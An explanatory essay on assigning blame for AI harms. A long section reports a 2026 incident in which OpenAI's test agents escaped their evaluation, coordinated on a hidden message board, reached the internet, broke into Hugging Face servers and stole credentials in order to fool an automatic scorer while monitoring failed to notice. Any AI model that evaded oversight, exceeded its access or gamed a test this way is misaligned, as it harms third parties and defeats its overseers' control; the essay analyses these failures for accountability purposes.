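# Who is to blame when an AI system built by a large organization causes harm

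## What makes someone blameworthy

Hundreds of people make a large AI system. Some choose its training data, others test it, and others decide when to sell it. A customer none of them has met may then use it. When the system causes harm, it may be that nobody intended the harm or saw everything that led to it. People still ask who is to blame. Victims want compensation or an apology, engineers want to prevent a repetition, and courts and regulators want to know whom to penalize.

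Philosophers have an old and fairly stable account of what blame requires. They developed it around individuals performing single acts, such as pressing a button or getting into a car. Applying it to an AI company takes some care with words, especially "responsible".

### Five ways of being responsible

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI program to pay rent subsidies. One Friday night the program misreads a file and stops the payments of 300 tenants, some of whom lose their homes. A clerk had uploaded the file in the format the manual required. An engineer on call at the software company was supposed to stop the program if it malfunctioned, but a product manager had switched off the alarms that would have alerted her. The same manager had read in a test report that the program misread files of this kind, but released it anyway to meet a deadline. The head of the housing office, who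 started the following Monday, must explain what happened to the city council, which can dismiss her. The software company's contract requires it to cover the city's losses from any error, whoever is at fault.

Each of these five parties is responsible in some ordinary sense. The clerk was a cause of the harm. The engineer had a role that included preventing it. The manager is blameworthy, meaning they deserve moral blame for a wrong, given what they did, knew and could control. The head of the office is accountable, meaning she has to explain the office's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The company is liable, meaning it has a duty, usually a legal one, to pay or make good for harm, and it would have this duty even if all its staff had behaved impeccably. In real cases, these senses usually overlap. The manager was also a cause and also had such a role, and the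 company might be blameworthy as well as liable, if companies can deserve blame at all.

### The conditions of blame

Accounts of blameworthiness divide its conditions more or less finely. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists two, control and knowledge. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI, lists three: causal involvement, knowledge, and autonomy in the sense of being able to weigh options and decide. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect of one another. All of them assume a candidate whom it makes sense to blame. Together they yield five conditions:

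1. **Moral agency.** The party can understand moral reasons and act on them.
2. **Causal contribution.** Something the party did, or failed to do, was a cause of the harm.
3. **Wrongdoing.** The party breached a moral duty or fell below an expected standard of care.
4. **Knowledge.** The party knew what it was doing and what might come of it, or could and should have known.
5. **Control.** The party could in practice have chosen not to contribute.

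Young children and animals do not meet the condition of moral agency. *Moral Responsibility*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as exempt from blame altogether, whereas an ordinary adult with an excuse escapes blame only for the act in question. Most philosophers exempt AI systems too, though for different reasons. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. The handbook chapter argues that it is absurd to blame something that nobody's anger or punishment can affect, but leaves open whether future machines might be different. On either view, the most conspicuous cause of the harm is not a candidate for blame, so the search moves to people and organizations.

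A person can easily be a cause of harm without being to blame for it. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory that defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set: a group of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that element. The clerk's upload and the manager's decision both meet this test. In an AI company, a great many people's actions will meet it, so listing the causes does little to show who is to blame. Blame also requires wrongdoing, since a person who did everything that duty and due care required is not to blame for what followed.

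The knowledge condition has several parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To blame John directly, it seems we must suppose that he knew what the button did, knew that pressing it was wrong (or at least knew the facts that made it wrong), and saw what might happen. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. "Knowledge" is used loosely here, because a true belief based on poor evidence seems to be enough. Someone who poisons a person with arsenic is still to blame if his only reason for believing it was arsenic was the word of a notorious liar. By the same reasoning, an executive who correctly suspects that a product is dangerous cannot use the lack of proof as an excuse.

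People lack control when they act under duress, or when no available action would have made a difference. Philosophers disagree about how much control someone must have to be blameworthy. Harry Frankfurt imagined Jones, who does wrong for his own reasons while a bystander stands ready to force him if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully to blame. Van de Poel and Sand observe in *Responsibility beyond Control* that new technology gives people more control over their surroundings but also creates risks that they can hardly control.

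### Excuses and justifications

Someone accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification, arguing that the act wasn't wrong, or an excuse, admitting that it was wrong but arguing that they deserve less blame or none. Suppose an on-call engineer abruptly shuts down a system that a hospital relies on. If the system was corrupting patients' records, she has a justification and can dispute wrongdoing (condition 3). If the system was working properly but someone had forged an alarm that she had no way of checking, she may concede that the shutdown was a mistake and plead ignorance (condition 4).

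The line between justification and excuse is not sharp. Some would say that the engineer's reasonable mistake justified the shutdown, others that it only excused her. The philosopher Marcia Baron, in *Justifications and Excuses*, connects this disagreement with another, over whether "justified" mainly describes the action or the person who did it. Baron takes it to describe the person, which makes it easier to say that the engineer was justified, since she had good grounds for what she did even though she was wrong about the facts.

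### Negligence and culpable ignorance

Many harms come from people who were not thinking about the danger. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A negligent person fails to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take, often without noticing the risk. In common-law countries, Porter and colleagues explain, a claimant who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant was thinking about the danger.

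Moral blame for negligence is harder to explain, because ignorance usually excuses people. The standard answer is that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* gives the example of an energy company's chief executive who does not know that a chosen strategy will release billions of tons of avoidable carbon dioxide. Blame seems out of place if the executive could not have known. But if the executive should have found out, the ignorance is culpable and is at best a partial excuse.

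Suppose John mistook the treadmill button for a light switch. He may have thrown away the manual unread, or ignored the warning sign above the button. Whether he is to blame for his ignorance then depends on whether he was to blame for what the philosopher Holly Smith called a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later on. If blame requires awareness, John was to blame for throwing the manual away only if he realized at the time that he ought to keep it, or if he was to blame for not realizing that, which raises the same question again. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have argued that this chain can end only at a moment when the person did something they consciously believed was wrong. Such moments are probably rare, and Rosen adds that outsiders can hardly ever identify them, so if the argument is right, much everyday blame is a mistake.

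Most philosophers think the argument must go wrong somewhere, though they disagree about where. William FitzPatrick describes a ruthless businessman, Mr. Potter, who sincerely regards his methods as fair. FitzPatrick argues that Potter is to blame for his ignorance because it comes from arrogance and incuriosity that he had every opportunity to correct. Levy replies that Potter has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct anything, so nobody can reasonably expect him to. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Fernando Rudy argues that the notion of control behind the argument is too restrictive, and bases his alternative on people's capacities. On such views, it can be enough that a person could and should have known better. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible, and knows that it might do serious harm, can be to blame for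 going ahead even if the uncertainty is nobody's fault.

Guerrero's point is the most relevant to AI developers. They usually know that they are releasing a system whose behavior they cannot fully predict, which gives them a reason to hold off or investigate further. John, by contrast, had no idea that there was a treadmill. Condition 4, "could and should have known", reflects the majority view rather than the stricter standard of Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy. Applying that standard requires evidence of what particular people were thinking, such as a warning that someone read and disregarded.

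### Blame for a later loss of control

A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel, loses all control, and badly injures a cyclist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* still counts the driver as responsible, because the driver knew of the risk, was able to weigh it, and chose to get into the car. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls responsibility direct when a person meets every condition for it at the time of the act, and derivative when the person fails one of the conditions then but met it at some suitable earlier time. Culpable ignorance works the same way, except that the person lacks knowledge rather than control.

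Tracing blame to an earlier choice is an obvious approach when people start a machine they can no longer steer, but it depends on what they could foresee when they made that choice. Manuel Vargas has objected that in many textbook cases of tracing, the person could not have foreseen the eventual harm, so the earlier decision was innocent. Timpe replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that the problem shrinks considerably on a closer look at what the knowledge condition requires.

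Blame depends partly on how specific the foresight has to be. Vargas and Zimmerman require that the person could foresee the particular harm. Others think it is enough that the person could foresee harm of that type, and examples support this view. A teacher who skips preparation and then misinforms the class is to blame for the wrong answer, even if she didn't foresee the question. Tracing will often reach AI developers if foreseeing the type is enough, but almost never if they must foresee the particular harm, because they cannot say in advance what a system will do on a given day. The difficulty with the broader standard is specifying how broad a type may be, since anyone who releases anything can foresee "something bad". The type has to be narrow enough that people can work out which precautions to take.

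In *Tracing the Epistemic Condition*, the philosopher Matt King proposes relying on recklessness or negligence instead of tracing. The driver was reckless in setting off, and that may be enough to explain why the driver is to blame. In practice, an investigator would examine the decision to drive under either approach.

### Who makes and runs a large AI system

Any AI system has a developer who builds it, a deployer who uses it in a product or service, and a user who operates it. One company may fill all three roles, as when a laboratory runs its own model in its own experiments.

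At the developer, executives set the budget, the release date and the level of risk the company will accept. Researchers and engineers choose the data and training methods, which indirectly determine much of how the system behaves. Safety staff test the system for dangerous behavior and advise on its release, but often lack the power to block it. On-call staff monitor the running system and respond to alarms. Outside suppliers provide data, chips, cloud computing and pieces of software, and may know little about what the finished system is for. The organization that deploys the system decides what it may do, for example whether it can send payments or only draft them. The user gives the instructions and may be the only person present when something goes wrong. Regulators and certifying bodies are less directly involved.

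The people involved differ in how much they know and how much they control. A tester may know about a fault but have no say over the release, while an executive with the final say may never have heard of it. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to find a responsible individual, and "responsibility gap" for cases where blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it.

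### Why the question has several answers

Porter and colleagues treat "who is responsible?" as an incomplete version of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", in which each part must be specified. A may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. O may be a decision, action or omission, by a machine or by people, or a consequence such as a death. They distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They divide moral responsibility into two kinds. An act is attributable to people who caused it voluntarily and could foresee its results, so that it is fair to ask them for their reasons. People are "morally accountable" if they also fell short of a duty or standard and so deserve resentment or blame. Moral accountability in this sense is close to blameworthiness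 and has little to do with answering to a council or board.

Their worked example is an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees another vessel in its path. Before the operator can change course, the connection fails, and the ship switches to its own AI-based collision-avoidance system. It is raining hard, and nobody has cleaned the salt off the camera lenses. The system fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die.

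The operator was responsible for steering, and the failure to send a steering signal was a cause of the deaths, but the operator is not to blame for that failure because there was no connection through which to send one. If the operator could have alerted the other crew and did not, it may be fair to blame the operator for that separate omission. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could foresee what dirty cameras might lead to. The manufacturer judged the system safe to install, and whether it is to blame depends largely on whether it could have foreseen that the system's inability to recognize every obstacle was serious enough to kill. Legal liability may differ from blame. Lawyers for the dead sailors' families may prefer to sue over the cameras, because a camera fault is far easier to prove than a person's or company's responsibility for the software's failure. The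 AI system itself failed at its task, but it has no duties and is not accountable to anyone.

Porter and colleagues' method stops people from confusing one sense of "responsible" with another, for instance by concluding that the operator is to blame because steering was the operator's job. They do not say who is to blame, and the method cannot settle that by itself. Suppose an AI company's system, built by hundreds of people, does harm that none of them chose. Does any of them, or the organization itself, meet all five conditions? If none does, who should have to answer for the harm?

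## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task on its own, and OpenAI was running a great many of them at once. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and about a week passed before anyone there realized that they had.

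OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there is no customer to share the blame. Blame is still hard to assign because different people at the company knew different relevant facts. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports. The rest comes mainly from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously and from a lawsuit on which no court has ruled.

### A test of hacking ability

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses without help. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need. The agents therefore worked under weaker safeguards than those on OpenAI's public products. Most of the trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which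 it has since released.

OpenAI concluded afterwards that the test's setup had made bad behavior more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents seldom gave up, even on hopeless tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also let some agents reason at far greater length than its customers' models can. With more reasoning, some agents tried riskier things. Training may also have contributed. When the proper tools failed, some agents exploited weaknesses in their surroundings and sometimes earned a reward for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that such rewards can reinforce this behavior.

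None of these choices looks outrageous by itself. OpenAI could not measure how well an agent hacks if the agent refused to do it. But once OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, safety depended on the barrier around the test and on people watching what the agents did. People inside the company already had reason to doubt both when the attack began.

### Warnings before the attack

Two employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 29, 2026). The reporters had seen the messages. In Business Standard's longer reprint (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security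 measures.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needed to improve faster. In the reply as reported in a Chinese-language summary of the story, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, he did not deny that the exchange took place. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Their account does not show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the e-mails.

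The e-mails matter because the employees wrote them before anything had gone wrong, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. But they concerned poor monitoring in general and, as reported, did not predict that agents would attack an outside company. The claim that nothing changed also comes from two people, who may not have known everything the company did.

The next sign came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting out, although it was specifically this team that knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the emergency in early July did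 not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff who responded traced it to agents using the message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff then decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and it continued.

This is the clearest moment when people with relevant information chose to let the agents continue. How bad that decision was depends on what else they knew. Anyone who knew that agents had been reaching the internet for a month would have had a strong reason to halt the run, but someone who saw only odd traffic on an internal network during a hacking test might have taken it for part of the test. Even then, it would have been reasonable to ask the people running the test whether they expected the traffic.

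A week later, by July 4, the agents' activity had overloaded an internal software service and brought it down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team closed off one route that the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

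OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied for containing its models. The people who restarted the test had therefore repaired the damage without knowing why it mattered. Their ignorance may be culpable, because others in the company already had the missing facts. One team had seen agents on the internet in May, and responders had traced an alert to the message board eight days before the emergency began. The leaders may have asked around and nobody told them. If they did not ask, their ignorance looks much more like negligence.

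### The attack and its discovery

According to Forlini, the attack began on July 8 and peaked on July 11–13. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, later studied it at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

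The agents seem to have been cheating on the test. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get around. Some of the agents' written reasoning contains doubts about what they were doing. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then decided to finish the task.

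No human made any decision about the attack while it was happening, because no one at OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert even the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation. They connected the agents with the attack on July 20, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on July 21.

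Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. California's attorney general, who later sued the company, writes that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August statement, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised the alarm, its staff made the connection, and it notified Hugging Face. Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison took from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. In that timeline, the company found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they were already canceled.

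OpenAI's version and Willison's can both be true. The alert of July 19 may have started an investigation that found the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's answer may have confirmed the rest. The attorney general's version is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says staff noticed in May and June that agents were doing things they should not have been able to do. The two are easier to reconcile if "loss of control" means the attack itself. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did in all three accounts. That counts against OpenAI, because a company that cannot tell when its agents have left the test does not have much control over them, so it needs a better reason to run the test.

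### OpenAI's report

OpenAI said little at first. On July 23, Brockman avoided reporters' questions about the attack, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and said it would publish a report at the end.

The report came out on August 26 and ran to 37 pages. Its main concession is that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to The Next Web's headline, earlier signals could have prevented the breach. That is more than OpenAI conceded, but it is a fair inference, because the on-call staff made their decision eleven days before the attack began, and stopping the run for good on June 27 would very likely have prevented it.

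The phrase about hindsight works as an excuse because it implies that the signals looked like warnings only after everyone knew what had happened. That is believable for the leaders who responded to the outage, if nobody had told them about May. It is less believable for the on-call staff, who had traced the alert to its source, and hardly believable for executives who had read e-mails about poor monitoring.

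Outsiders have checked only part of the story. OpenAI says that advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate its understanding of events. METR and Redwood published 91 pages and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to study, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13. They therefore examined in great detail what the agents did after the restart, but not the decisions that people made before it, which matter most for blame. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would help in judging the evaluation team. Clear instructions to leave outside systems alone would show that the team had thought about the danger, and their absence might show that it had not.

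### California's complaint

By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the allegations.

Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The complaint blames the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, misleading the public about its safeguards, and obstructing the state's investigation. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than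 80 times during testing.

The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organizations lost, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The named defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to it. The complaint also lists a hundred unnamed defendants so that the state can add others later, but the state has not yet named any individual.

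OpenAI and California agree on several facts. OpenAI admits that it ran the models with reduced safeguards, a team saw signs of trouble in May, on-call staff let the run continue in June, and its monitoring failed to warn the researchers. It disputes the charge of secrecy. Pusateri pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and the company's contacts with Bonta's office. He said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the statement as reported, Pusateri did not address whether the attack was foreseeable or whether the company's culture put speed first.

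The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and Google has disclosed a similar incident. But according to 杨's summary, The New York Times found that OpenAI had the largest number of worrying incidents, and that experts considered some of them the most troubling. Other companies' failures are relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but they do not make OpenAI's conduct any more careful.

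"Entirely foreseeable" is an advocate's phrase, and whether it is true depends on what someone had to foresee. No one at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in the second week of July. But it may be enough to foresee harm of the same type, which here is something like agents leaving the test and misusing other people's computers. OpenAI was testing the skills agents would need to do this, and from late May a team knew that some agents had reached the internet. Anyone who knew both facts could have foreseen this type of harm and worked out that the precaution was to stop the run until someone had closed the gap. The leaders who restarted the test knew which skills it was testing but, by OpenAI's account, did not grasp that some agents had reached the internet.

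The 80 episodes would strengthen the case that the attack was foreseeable if most of them came before July, but would show that the danger persisted if most came later. Their significance also depends on what counts as losing control, which might include anything from ignoring an instruction to breaking into a hospital's records. Until the details are public, the figure is better support for a general worry about OpenAI's testing than for a claim about what anyone knew in June.

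Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A lawsuit against the company can leave open which it was, but anyone assigning blame has to decide, because ignoring a sign after noticing it is close to recklessness, while missing one is negligence at worst. Both probably happened, among different people. If The New York Times' account is right, executives ignored a warning about monitoring. The leaders of the July response seem to have missed what the May team saw.

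### Candidates for blame

Critics have mostly blamed OpenAI's leadership. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus 2026), the AI commentator Gary Marcus called for OpenAI's management to be replaced and said that the board should be liable if it did nothing. The reported e-mails support replacing the management better than they support holding the board liable, because they went to executives, who controlled the schedule and could have delayed the tests or paid for better monitoring. The executives would have a defense if they had looked into the concern and found good reason to think the monitoring adequate, but an answer about release dates does not suggest that they did.

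The board is a harder case. It oversees the executives, and its Safety and Security Committee is specifically responsible for safety. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni's open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addresses that committee as one of three bodies with oversight responsibility for safety. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just dismissed the three employees. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and they said this was a pretext. The directors' role in preventing harm does not by itself make them to blame for it. That depends on whether the warnings reached them and, if not, whether they should have made sure that such warnings would.

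The employees closest to the machines were in some ways better placed to act than anyone above them. On June 27, the on-call staff had more recent and more specific information than the executives ever received by e-mail. They were able to stop the test but may not have felt free to, since executives, if the newspaper's account is right, had answered a safety concern by pointing to the release date. The evaluation team had chosen a risky test and knew how capable the models were, but it never received the alerts that would have shown the need to intervene.

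The table compares each candidate with the five conditions of blame. The entries are provisional, and those for the executives depend on The New York Times' account being accurate.

| Candidate | 1. Moral agency | 2. Causal contribution | 3. Wrongdoing | 4. Knowledge | 5. Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | Yes | Yes: they let the run continue on June 27 | Unclear: depends on what a careful responder would have done | Partly: they knew of the message board, but perhaps not of the internet access | Probably: they decided whether the run needed to stop |
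| Evaluation team | Yes | Yes: they ran the test | Unclear: weak safeguards had a purpose but called for close watching | Partly: they knew the models could hack, but no alert told them of the attack | Partly: they could shape the test, but could not react to what they did not see |
| Executives | Yes | Probably: better monitoring might have stopped the attack | Probably: they put the release date ahead of a safety warning | Probably: they had a written warning about monitoring, though not about this attack | Yes: they controlled the schedule |
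| Board | Yes, as individuals | At most by omission | Unclear: depends on how well it supervised the executives | Unclear whether any warning reached it | Partly: it could demand changes, but did not run the tests |
| Company | Disputed | Yes | Probably, if a company can do wrong in its own right | Disputed: its staff had the facts, but apparently nobody put them together | Yes, until the agents left the test |
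| Models | No, in most philosophers' view | Yes: they carried out the attack | No, if they have no moral duties | In a thin sense: some wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorized | Disputed: they selected their actions, but perhaps could not have chosen otherwise |

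## How an organization divides knowledge and control

Large organizations split up work so that nobody has to understand all of it. Testers can work without meeting customers, and salespeople can work without reading test reports. This lets hundreds of people build something that none of them could build alone. But the facts that would reveal a danger and the power to act on it can easily end up with different people. According to OpenAI, the leaders who restarted its test in July did not know that another team had seen agents on the internet in May.

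This can happen even when everyone is careful. In the housing office example, suppose the software company had divided the product manager's role among four people. A tester finds that the program misreads one rare type of file, but lists the fault as minor because, as far as she knows, no customer uses such files. An account manager knows that the city uses them but has never heard of the fault. An operations engineer turns off the alarms for weekend maintenance, unaware that a new version goes live that Friday. A release manager, who does not know about the maintenance, sees good test results and approves the new version. That night it stops the payments of 300 tenants.

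If any one of the four had acted differently, the tenants would have kept their money. But none of them knew enough to see the danger, and each met the standard of a careful colleague with the same information. Control was divided too. The tester who found the fault could not block the release, and the release manager, who could, had no reason to. It would have been reckless to go ahead knowing everything the four knew between them, but no one person knew all of it.

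This is the problem of many hands, which Thompson first described in 1980 in writing about government officials. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he writes that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible", which implies that the obstacle is not always a lack of evidence.

### Hidden blame and missing blame

Sometimes a particular person is to blame but outsiders cannot tell who. If the tester had warned the release manager about the city's files, and the release manager had deleted the message, the release manager would be to blame. Investigators might still fail to identify her, since all four employees could truthfully say that someone else had made a mistake without which the harm would not have happened. With a copy of the deleted message, investigators could identify her.

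In the story as first told, even a complete record of what the four employees wrote and thought would show that each acted reasonably. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they define the problem of many hands as a morally troubling gap in how a group distributes responsibility. Their definition covers duties as well as blame, so a gap can exist before anything goes wrong. At the software company, nobody had the job of comparing the list of known faults with the list of files that customers use.

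The blame may lie in the failure to assign that job. If a director knew, or should have found out, that nobody read the list of minor faults, the director's ignorance of this particular fault is culpable. An investigator who questions only the four employees will conclude that nobody was at fault, even though someone higher up left the job unassigned. Companies have an interest in that conclusion. The political scientist Mark Bovens, who developed Thompson's analysis, pointed out that responsibility seems to shrink as more people share it. Each of a hundred contributors can feel that a hundredth of the blame is hardly worth mentioning.

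### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

Thompson argued in 1980 against the common response of blaming whoever is in charge. Senior officials inherit many policies from their predecessors and cannot supervise every decision their subordinates make. If they could not have prevented the harm, punishing them is unfair. Often they announce that they "take responsibility" but lose nothing by it, and the inquiry stops.

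Another response is to blame the organization instead of its members. Thompson objects that this makes all the members equally blameworthy or excuses all of them, whatever each of them did. He also argues that it does not avoid the question of individuals, because members suffer when the organization pays a penalty, and individual officials have to carry out any reforms. He accepts fining organizations but thinks individuals should be held responsible too.

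Thompson thinks investigators could find many more blameworthy individuals if they stopped accepting weak excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organization, since employees are replaceable. But if it excuses one employee, it also excuses each possible replacement, and nobody is left to blame. Thompson therefore uses a test of causation under which an action can be a cause even if someone else would otherwise have done the same harm. This test is close to the one Porter and colleagues take from legal theory.

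Thompson is equally strict about ignorance as an excuse. To be blamed, officials need only have been able to foresee the type of harm. An oil executive whose company rewards people for finishing fast should expect some drilling team to skip a procedure, even without knowing which team or which procedure. When officials say they "had no choice", they usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, which others can judge against the available alternatives.

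Describing the harm more precisely also helps. No single person caused all the damage of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but particular people approved riskier pipes than their company's standards allowed. Thompson concedes that the damage still exceeds the sum of everyone's mistakes. This is weaker evidence of missing blame than it seems, because a harm can be out of proportion to the blame for it even when only one person is involved. For example, a driver who glances at a phone may hit nobody or may kill a whole family.

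### Who could have prevented the harm?

Some researchers have tried to state the problem mathematically, starting from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have done otherwise. In their stricter version, someone is "counterfactually responsible" for a bad outcome only if that person could have taken an action certain to prevent it, whatever anyone else did.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the consequences with two factories on a river. Fifteen kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. Each factory decides whether to dump its whole stock without knowing what the other will do. Both factories dump their stock, and the fish die.

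| Factory A's stock | Factory B's stock | Who could have made sure that the fish lived? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | Only A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Either factory |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

Factories A and B each have a stock of pollutant, and dumping 20 kilograms would kill the fish but dumping 10 would not. If A has 20 kilograms and B has 10, only A can guarantee the fish's survival by holding back. If each has 10 kilograms, the fish die only if both factories dump, so either could have saved them and both are responsible. If each has 20 kilograms, neither is responsible, because neither could guarantee the fish's survival by holding back while the other might still dump.

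The definition has a strange result in that last case. If A dumps its 20 kilograms and B dumps nothing, A alone has killed the fish, yet A is not responsible under the definition because it could not be sure that B would dump nothing. Hardly anyone would accept that as a defense. On Thompson's account, A's dumping is clearly a cause, and it would be one even if B had dumped as well.

The definition can also pick out the wrong person. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry, which they assume was too heavy to stop in time. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on and the lorry driver could not have prevented it, so the uncle is the one counterfactually responsible, even though he was driving correctly. Because the definition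 measures a demanding kind of control and ignores whether anyone did wrong, a gap in counterfactual responsibility is not necessarily a gap in blame. The definition is more useful for comparing ways of organizing decisions.

#### Deciding in sequence

Suppose both factories have 20 kilograms, but B now decides after A and knows what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and still nobody could have guaranteed their survival. Ordering the decisions therefore narrows the gap in responsibility but doesn't close it. Traffic rules about who gives way use the same principle by making clear which driver had to decide last.

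A could have held back, and B alone would then have been responsible for any harm to the fish. By dumping, A created a situation in which nobody was responsible. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility for creating that situation "second-order" responsibility.

Peer review at an academic conference shows how responsibility can move up an organization. If a reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If the committee chair never assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for not assigning one. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a substitute, responsibility moves up another level.

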